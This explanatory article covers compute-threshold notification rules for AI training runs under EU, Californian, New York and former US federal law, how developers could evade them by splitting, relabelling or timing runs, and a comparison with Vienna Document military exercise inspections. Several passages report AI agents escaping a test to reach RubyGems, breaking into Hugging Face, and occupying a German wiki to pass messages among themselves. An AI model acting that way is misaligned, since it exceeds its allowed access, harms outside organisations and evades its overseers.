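# Notification Rules for Large AI Training Runs and How to Make Them Hard to Evade

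## What is a notification rule for AI training, and how can one be evaded?

A notification rule for AI training requires a developer to tell a public authority about a training run, or about the resulting model, once the run passes a set size. A training run is a period of computation in which software uses data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its responses. Lawmakers usually express the size as an amount of computation, and the European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for the state's governor, defines a threshold of this kind as a simple decision rule in which an authority compares one quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. This makes the rule easy to apply, but a developer who doesn't want to report can evade it by keeping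 a run below the threshold or making it appear to be below.

### From training run to release

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. The first large stage is pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the training process rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones, based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on checking the answer. Developers alternate between these techniques and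 tests until the model does what they want. All of these techniques are training because they adjust the model's parameters.

A developer can use a finished model inside the company before anyone outside sees it, which is called internal deployment. The developer may later release the model by selling access to it or publishing its parameters for download, or may never release it. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally. A duty that begins with the training run covers a model that its developer uses internally for months to write code, which a duty that begins at release would miss. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches an obligation to the computation used for inference, which is the running of a finished model.

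According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. These figures are old for this field, and capability gains have since come increasingly from post-training, so the later stages now deserve more attention than the 1% figure would justify.

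The final run also accounts for only a small part of a developer's computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research and development compute spending that went to final runs. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The rest was spent on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher. Even so, lawmakers have to specify which computation belongs to which model. Cumulative training compute is the total computation that a rule counts towards one model across the stages of its development.

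### Counting the operations

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP per second for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

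Developers have two standard ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both. The first starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments that developers split text into). The factor is six because each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the software calculates the correction. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Meta's much larger Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens.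 The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, P should include only the active ones.

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. In another of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

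Suppose a developer plans to train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20% above the European threshold of 10^25. If the developer uses 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the chips together perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run takes 35 days and passes the threshold on the thirtieth day. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the run costs between $13 million and $25 million. A run of this size is no longer at the frontier. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, about 40 times as much.

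### Why lawmakers count computation

Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow. Computation is a crude proxy for both, as Heim and Koessler concede. Its great advantage for a notification rule is that developers know the figure early, because they have to work out how much computation a training run needs before they book, say, 10,000 chips for five weeks. Test results are available only after there is a model to test, and user numbers only after people start using it. *The California Report* calls the point at which a measure can be known its "determination time". Most alternatives to computation are known too late for prior notification, which requires a report before the activity starts.

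On the same hardware, ten times the computation also costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold leaves out university groups and small firms without a separate test of company size. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million and 10^26 FLOP at $70 million, on what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train above a fixed threshold, so it protects fewer of them from the rule.

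The last advantage, that outsiders can check the figure, is limited. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. But utilisation is hard to know from outside. The Commission assumed 50% in its examples, and Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training at the two Chinese companies, so an estimate based on perfect counts of chips and days could still be wrong by a factor of three. Where even those counts are missing, Epoch AI infers computation from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list from mid-2025 had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below but could not rule out.

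Such rough estimates can expose a developer who is far over the threshold and doesn't notify the authorities, but they can't settle a case like the hypothetical one, at 1.2 times the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the existing regimes and finds that they rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. *The California Report* warns, from experience with an earlier AI policy in New York, that a rule may fail when the regulated company alone decides whether the rule applies to it.

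### Notification, approval, licensing and prohibition

Under a pure notification rule, the developer reports to the authority and can carry on without an answer, whereas an approval rule makes it wait until the authority agrees. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?*, which takes American drug regulation as its model, defines approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. A licence can also cover the company and its operations. The campaign group ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence for developers and operators of models above certain compute thresholds. It would also prohibit some capabilities altogether, including unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement.

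In practice, a government can turn voluntary review into an approval requirement without changing the law. A US executive order provides for voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release and expressly creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Yet after previewing GPT-5.6 to the government in 2026, OpenAI first released it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration gave what the news site Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards this as effectively government approval. A developer who expects a notice to lead to a delay has more reason to avoid giving one.

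Early notice gives the authority time to ask how the developer protects the model's parameters before there is anything worth stealing, to prepare tests, and to compare the declared run with a cloud company's records. The authority has five weeks before the run ends if the hypothetical developer gives notice on the first day, but less than six days if it gives notice when the count passes 10^25. Larger runs leave more time, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons for developers to avoid runs of more than about nine months.

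A duty to notify also makes an undeclared large training run a breach in itself. An authority that discovers one can establish the breach without showing that the model is dangerous.

### Splitting, relabelling and timing

Suppose the developer wants its model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and does not want to report it.

A developer could divide a training run between two affiliated companies. Each performs 6 × 10^24 FLOP, with the second continuing from the parameters that the first produced, and each compares only its own part with the threshold. Dividing one activity into parts that each stay below the threshold is called splitting. In banking law, the same conduct is called structuring, as when a customer breaks up a large cash deposit to avoid a report. The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, under which the authority adds separate activities together before comparing the total with the threshold.

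The developer could instead keep the run whole and relabel part of it, which means describing that part as a kind of activity the rule does not count. The Commission's guidelines exclude some computation, including model evaluations and exploratory research that produces only lessons for the researchers. If the developer records 3 × 10^24 FLOP of real training as one of these activities, the counted total falls to 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

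It could also keep both the sum and the description honest and evade the rule through timing, which means choosing when an activity starts, grows or is declared so that notice comes late or is never due. For example, it could declare the run in its last week. Or it could stop at 9 × 10^24, deploy the model and do the rest of the training afterwards, hoping that nobody counts training after deployment.

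In all these cases the chips perform the same 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which separates evasion from lawful planning below the threshold. If the developer cuts its model to 150 billion parameters and keeps the same data, the run takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and no notice is due, even if the threshold was the only reason for the cut. Heim and Koessler argue that one strength of compute thresholds is that a developer cannot simply use less computation and keep the same capabilities. They are right about the smaller model, which avoids notification but performs worse. But their argument does not apply to a developer who performs every operation and alters only the count.

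Honest error and evasion are hard to tell apart. Before a run starts, nobody knows exactly how long reinforcement learning will last or how well the chips will perform. The Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and expects developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore be honest even if the run ends above the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^25, but a developer trying to evade the rule would choose much the same figure.

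The arrangement of the work is also weak evidence of evasion, because developers have ordinary reasons to train in stages, move between clusters and resume training an old model. It is more useful to ask whether the developer would have arranged the work this way without the threshold. An anti-avoidance rule makes this a legal test by disregarding arrangements made to escape a duty, and the authority must prove that the developer had that purpose. An aggregation rule does not require this proof, but it also catches some developers who had no such purpose.

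European states agreed to a similar rule for military exercises. Under its most recent version, the Vienna Document of 2011, they announce exercises above certain numbers of troops and weapons. They had reasons to stay below these thresholds, since announcing an exercise meant revealing what their forces were doing and could bring foreign observers.

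## What must AI developers report today?

Under the European and American laws in force in December 2026, the hypothetical developer with a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP must make at most one training report, to the European Commission. That report is clearly required only if the developer intends to offer the model in the European Union. California's rules start at 10^26 FLOP, as will New York's from January 2027. Neither state requires a report when a run begins. A developer's duties there start when it releases the model, uses it internally or has a serious incident with it.

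| Instrument | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | What | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training: above 10^25 FLOP, reached or foreseen | Provider of the model | European Commission | Compute estimate and method | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office of the Commission | The incident and the measures taken | As above | As above |
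| California, SB 53 | Release of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Its developer | The public | Transparency report | $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Internal use, usually every three months | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of risk assessments | As above | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Office of Emergency Services | The incident, within 15 days | As above | As above |
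| New York, RAISE Act | Release, internal use and incidents; large developers also register | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million revenue | The public and a new state office | Much as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Applies from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10^26 operations, ongoing or planned; large computing clusters | Companies | Commerce Department | Training plans, security, test results | $10,000 or a year in prison | Revoked January 2025 |

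### The European notice

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can adjust this threshold through secondary legislation.

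According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider, meaning the company that develops a model and places it on the European market, must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts, so the two weeks can begin before training does.

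The notice is short. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The hypothetical developer would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and explain that it had multiplied the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. The guidelines don't list the location of the data centre or the dates of the run among these items, and a developer that used the parameter formula would not need to mention its chips. An official who wanted to compare the notice with a cloud company's records would probably have to ask for more information.

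A provider can also use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding the model's architecture, size, data and training techniques. A provider who contests the classification therefore discloses much more than one who accepts it. Safeguards don't help the argument, because the Commission considers a risky model risky even if its safeguards are good. The provider must comply with the extra duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts behind it later change substantially, the provider must notify again.

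The hypothetical developer would have a decent case. The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time, and it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The developer's run is far below the frontier, so if the model's benchmark scores are equally modest, it is not among the most advanced. This lawful option makes evasion near the threshold less attractive, though the developer can't know the outcome in advance.

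If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns of it. The extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider can't delay them by not notifying. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as the number of parameters and users. For these models, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider that trims a run to 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the duty to notify but may still face the other duties. However, the Commission can use either power only if it knows that the model exists.

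### Fines, requests and the public record

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million, about what the hypothetical run costs.

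The Commission can fine a provider for failing to notify. It can also fine a provider for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions and for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can test models, order a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before ordering such measures, it will usually hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

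The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission announced on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, which The Star also reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). According to Cornelißen, most requests went to firms that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Starting with these firms makes sense if the Office wants to find missing notices, because it is less likely to have overlooked companies it is already in contact with. A lack of staff may be a bigger problem. Christoph describes the unit responsible for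 systemic-risk models as small and cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether providers comply with the duty to notify. Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published a list or a count of notices. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission confirms only that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which it calls its first tool of choice. Without a published list, nobody outside the Commission can check the notices against Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold.

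More is publicly known about incident reports. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In 2026 researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act required for that incident.

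The RubyGems case is the clearest official acknowledgement so far of a missed report under these rules. It was easier to detect than a missing training notice would be, because the agents interfered with someone else's system and outside researchers published what had happened. A training run in the developer's own data centre has no victim who might complain.

### Models that never leave the company

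Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies when a developer trains a model far above the threshold but uses it only internally. The law firm Weil answers "generally, no", unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects people's rights. The Act's wording partly supports this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and its definition of a provider assumes that a model is placed on the market.

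The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. They consider the main exception narrow because it exempts only systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four interpretations of Article 2 that would bring internal models within the Act, and treats the research exemption as an especially complicated objection. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies can't assume the Act doesn't apply to AI they keep in-house.

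The Commission's lifecycle argument is about how long a provider's duties last, so it doesn't settle the dispute over whether a company that never offers its model to anyone is a provider. Weil's exceptions look more promising for the broad reading. If engineers use an internal model to write and maintain the code of a service that the company sells, one can argue that the model is essential to the service. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

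A current EU investigation may force a decision on this issue. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The article also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

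Until this is settled, a developer that plans a European release clearly has to notify during training at the latest, but one that plans to keep the model in-house can argue that it doesn't have to notify. It can still decide to release the model in Europe later.

### The American rule that Washington dropped

The United States briefly required developers to report on powerful AI models whether or not they released them. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The provisional threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their ongoing and planned training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests.

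The order also required any company that acquired or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips reach that speed at their peak. The Department could therefore have compared the training reports with the cluster reports, although many of the same companies would have filed both.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Department's export controls, proposed to make this reporting quarterly. A company would notify the Bureau if it had carried out a training run using more than 10^26 operations during the quarter or planned one within the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau finalized the rule. The penalties would have been weak in any case. Under the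 Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on which the order relied, the maximum fine for withholding information is $10,000, though a court can also impose up to a year in prison.

Nothing comparable has replaced it at the federal level. The pre-release review that the current administration offers is voluntary on paper.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A company can therefore legally become a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run, but it does not have to tell the state. Kwon and Casper note that California has no registration system for identifying such developers.

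Developers must make their first regular report when they release a model, by publishing a description of it and its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of such assessments for models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover risk, so a company can file one without disclosing how much computation it used or what it is training now. Kwon and Casper also criticise the lack of independent verification and of any definition of using a model "extensively" inside the company.

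An early dispute shows how much enforcement depends on public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The group could make the allegation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report for the released model. If OpenAI had kept the model for internal use, outsiders would have had only the framework.

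New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue. It adds a register of large developers, which Kwon and Casper consider an improvement, though the register identifies the companies and not their internal systems. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. California protects employees who report violations, but Kwon and Casper find no such protection in New York's law.

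California defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The case of OpenAI's agents on the German wiki would probably not qualify. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, and proposed expanding them.

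The state fines are also small for companies of this size. At the prices assumed for the hypothetical run, 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million to $210 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 1% of that cost.

### Bills in Congress

Kwon and Casper examined an earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. It would let officials demand code, data and model parameters, but they would already have to know which companies to ask, and enforcement would begin only at release.

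*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, describes three newer proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but this requirement would not by itself reveal a training run while it is under way.

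The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about a training run from the people working on it even if the company had not sent a notice. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reporting requirements could continue alongside a federal system.

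### Large runs that no duty reaches

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the European rules, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. This group includes Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, even though its training used almost four times the threshold amount of compute.

A more lasting gap depends on where a developer sells its model. Weil advises American providers who want to stay outside the AI Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. If the hypothetical developer does this and sells its model only in the United States, it has nothing to report under any of the rules in the table, because its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP fall below the California and New York thresholds. The same is true of any run between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP whose developer stays out of the EU market.

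A much larger run can also go unreported if the company has little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises a billion dollars from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost roughly $325 million to $625 million at the same prices as before. It sells nothing yet and uses the model only for its own research. Because its revenue is below $500 million, it does not have to send California summaries of internal use, and it will not have to send them to New York either. Unless it has a serious incident, it does not have to make any state report before release. On the narrow reading of the AI Act, it does not have to report anything to the Commission. Executive Order 14110 had no revenue test and did not depend on release, so it would have covered this run from the planning stage.

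## What did European states agree to announce, and how was it inspected?

European governments spent almost four decades developing a notification rule for military exercises. Like the AI rules, it sets a size threshold and a deadline, but it also allows inspections. Since 1987, any participating state has been able to send inspectors to an area where it suspects an undeclared exercise. The host must admit them unless it has already accepted its annual quota of inspections.

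The governments wanted to reduce the risk that one side would mistake the other's military exercises for preparations to attack. They started with a modest measure and tightened it twice.

### From Helsinki to Vienna

Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, adopted *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They agreed to tell one another about manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days before the start, or as early as possible for those arranged at shorter notice. But they declared that this measure "rests upon a voluntary basis". Each host could decide whether to invite observers, and the Final Act did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union agreed to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, so it could exercise any number of troops farther inland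 without notice.

The same states closed most of these gaps in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). They lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice period to 42 days and extended the duty to the whole of Europe. They also made the measures "politically binding", meaning that governments committed to comply, but no court can enforce the commitment.

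The threshold was one of the last points in dispute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO had wanted a lower figure but gave way in the final days, and its military advisers did not expect the compromise to make much difference. This was reasonable if governments planned their exercises first and then checked whether they had to announce them.

The Stockholm rules set a much earlier deadline for the largest exercises. By 15 November, each state sent the others a calendar of its notifiable activities for the following year. It could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was on the calendar, and it had to announce one of more than 75,000 a year before that deadline. A government that missed the November deadline was supposed to postpone the exercise or make it smaller, whereas a late notice to the European Commission does not stop a training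 run.

The first Vienna Document followed in 1990. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995, and the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* is politically binding too.

| Document | States announce | Notice | States invite observers | Inspections a host must accept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | If they wish | None | Voluntary |
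| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | From 17,000 troops | Three a year | Politically binding |
| Vienna, 2011 | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 42 days | From 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Three a year, plus evaluation visits | Politically binding |

States must announce an exercise if it reaches any one of these figures. Since Stockholm, they have had to announce landings from the sea and parachute assaults at a lower threshold of 3,000 troops. The rules still don't cover exercises on the territory of the United States or Canada, although both countries take part, or Russian exercises east of the Urals.

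### What counts as one exercise

A state that plans an exercise with 10,000 troops from two brigades is above the first Vienna threshold, so it must notify all the other states in writing at least 42 days ahead. Its notice is much more detailed than the one a developer sends to the Commission. The Vienna form builds on the Stockholm rules, which required a notice to include the purpose of the exercise, the level of command, the number of troops from each country, the tanks and artillery, the area and the dates of each phase. Other governments could compare nearly all of this with satellite images.

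If the state adds another 3,000 troops, it reaches the second threshold and must also invite observers from all the other states. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) gives the same two figures, 9,000 and 13,000. Observers receive a map and daily briefings, visit the larger combat units and talk to commanders. They may stay as long as the exercise remains above the threshold. Other governments therefore know about an exercise with between 9,000 and 13,000 troops, but they have no right to watch it unless one of them uses an inspection.

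Both duties depend on what a government counts as one exercise. Since Stockholm, the rules have covered land forces in the same exercise "under a single operational command". If two forces of 8,000 train side by side in the same week under one commander, they form an exercise of 16,000, which the host must announce and open to observers. With two commanders, the host can present them as separate exercises of 8,000 and need not announce either. *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (European Leadership Network, 2025) identifies the single-command wording as the gap that lets governments structure exercises to avoid transparency.

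The negotiators included the phrase because armies train all the time, and without some test of which units belong together, a host would have to add up every unit in the field. But the host chooses its own command structure and can change it on paper without moving any soldiers. Two affiliated companies that split a training run have the same freedom if a rule depends only on who is formally in charge of each part.

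A state can stay under the troop thresholds by rotating soldiers, because the thresholds apply to the peak number taking part "at any time during the activity". If 8,000 soldiers train for a week and a different 8,000 replace them for the second week, the count is still 8,000. A rule that adds up all the operations in an AI training run doesn't have this weakness, because spreading the same operations over more weeks doesn't change the total.

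The Stockholm notice also had to explain how the exercise related to other notifiable activities. This helped when two large exercises were connected, but it left out any nearby exercise too small to be notifiable, which an outsider would want to know about.

A state that held only small exercises could once go for years without announcing anything. The OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012) changed this by requiring a state with no notifiable exercise in a calendar year to announce one below the thresholds. The state chooses which exercise to announce, guided by military significance, so the rule is more useful for keeping up the practice of notification than for finding activity a government wants to hide.

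### Exercises without warning

Armies sometimes order troops out without warning to test how fast they can react. Announcing such a snap exercise 42 days ahead would spoil the test, so the Stockholm and Vienna rules make an exception for activities "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved". If the exercise is above the threshold, the state must still notify other states, but it can wait until the troops start moving. It need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

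Surprise readiness inspections still require notice when they start, so the European Leadership Network slightly overstates the exception when it describes them as exempt from the rules. In practice, though, the exception removes most of the benefit of prior notification. It also depends on whether the troops knew in advance, even though the ministry that gave the order may have planned the exercise for months. In *Beyond Zapad 2017*, Litzenberger (2017) writes that the negotiators limited observation because it is hard to arrange at short notice, and never meant states to use the exception routinely. Litzenberger was the deputy US representative to NATO from 2014 to 2017 and is not a neutral source, but the 72-hour limit supports this reading, because it would make little sense if the negotiators had wanted to keep observers away from snap exercises altogether.

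### Asking about unusual activity

The Vienna Document has a separate procedure for military activity that alarms another state, whatever the number of troops. If a state's forces are active outside their normal peacetime locations in a way that is unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant, another state can send it a request for an explanation, stating its concern. The state that receives the request must reply within 48 hours.

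If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the first state can ask for a meeting, which must also take place within 48 hours. Either state can then call a meeting of all the participating states. A government can get an answer on the record, or show the other states that it received none, in less than a week.

The procedure usefully supplements a threshold because a state can't avoid it by keeping an exercise at 8,900 troops or by calling it two exercises. Its weakness is that the state under suspicion writes the answer. *Use and abuse of international law* (Lehti 2023) describes how governments can weaken such consultations by answering only part of the question, citing administrative rules to postpone a meeting, or providing incomplete or deceptive information. Many states tried to use the mechanism during Russia's build-up near Ukraine in April 2021 and again that December, according to the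 Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, but it did not stop the invasion in February 2022.

### How an inspection works

Inspection was the main achievement at Stockholm, because the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to let foreign officers inspect its forces on Soviet territory, with no right to refuse an inspection. The procedure the CSCE adopted there is still the basis of the Vienna system.

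A state that doubts another's compliance sends a request with its reasons and the coordinates of the area it wants to see. The host must agree within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. It can dispute the reasons but cannot prevent or delay the inspection by doing so. A host with 15,000 undeclared troops in the field therefore has a day and a half to disperse them or prepare an explanation.

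The team has at most four inspectors, who can split into two groups. They have 48 hours in the area and can survey it from the ground, from the air or both. They bring their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and officers of the host state accompany them throughout. The inspecting state then sends its report to all participating states, so a country that can't afford many inspections still benefits from other countries' inspections.

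The host can keep inspectors out of military installations, sensitive points, ships, vehicles and aircraft. To prevent abuse, the negotiators barred hosts from restricting areas where notifiable activities can take place, except for installations kept as small as possible. The limits on access suit the purpose, because an inspector checking whether 9,000 or 20,000 troops are present needs an unobstructed view more than entry to sensitive sites or equipment.

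No state has to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. An inspection does not count towards the three if force majeure, meaning circumstances outside the parties' control, prevents it. The inspecting state keeps its right to inspect, but the exercise may end before it can do so. The Stockholm text did not define force majeure or appoint anyone to decide whether a host had invoked it honestly.

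The Vienna Document kept the quota of three inspections and added evaluation visits. On these visits, officers check whether a particular unit exists as described in the information its state provides each year about its forces, whereas inspections show what troops are doing in the field. A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it has reported, up to 15 visits.

### What the system achieved

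States used these rights routinely, carrying out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. If each of the 56 states that now apply the document accepted its full quota of three inspections a year, the total would be 168, so the average was a little over half the maximum. That is a high share, since the maximum includes quotas for states as small as Monaco and the Holy See.

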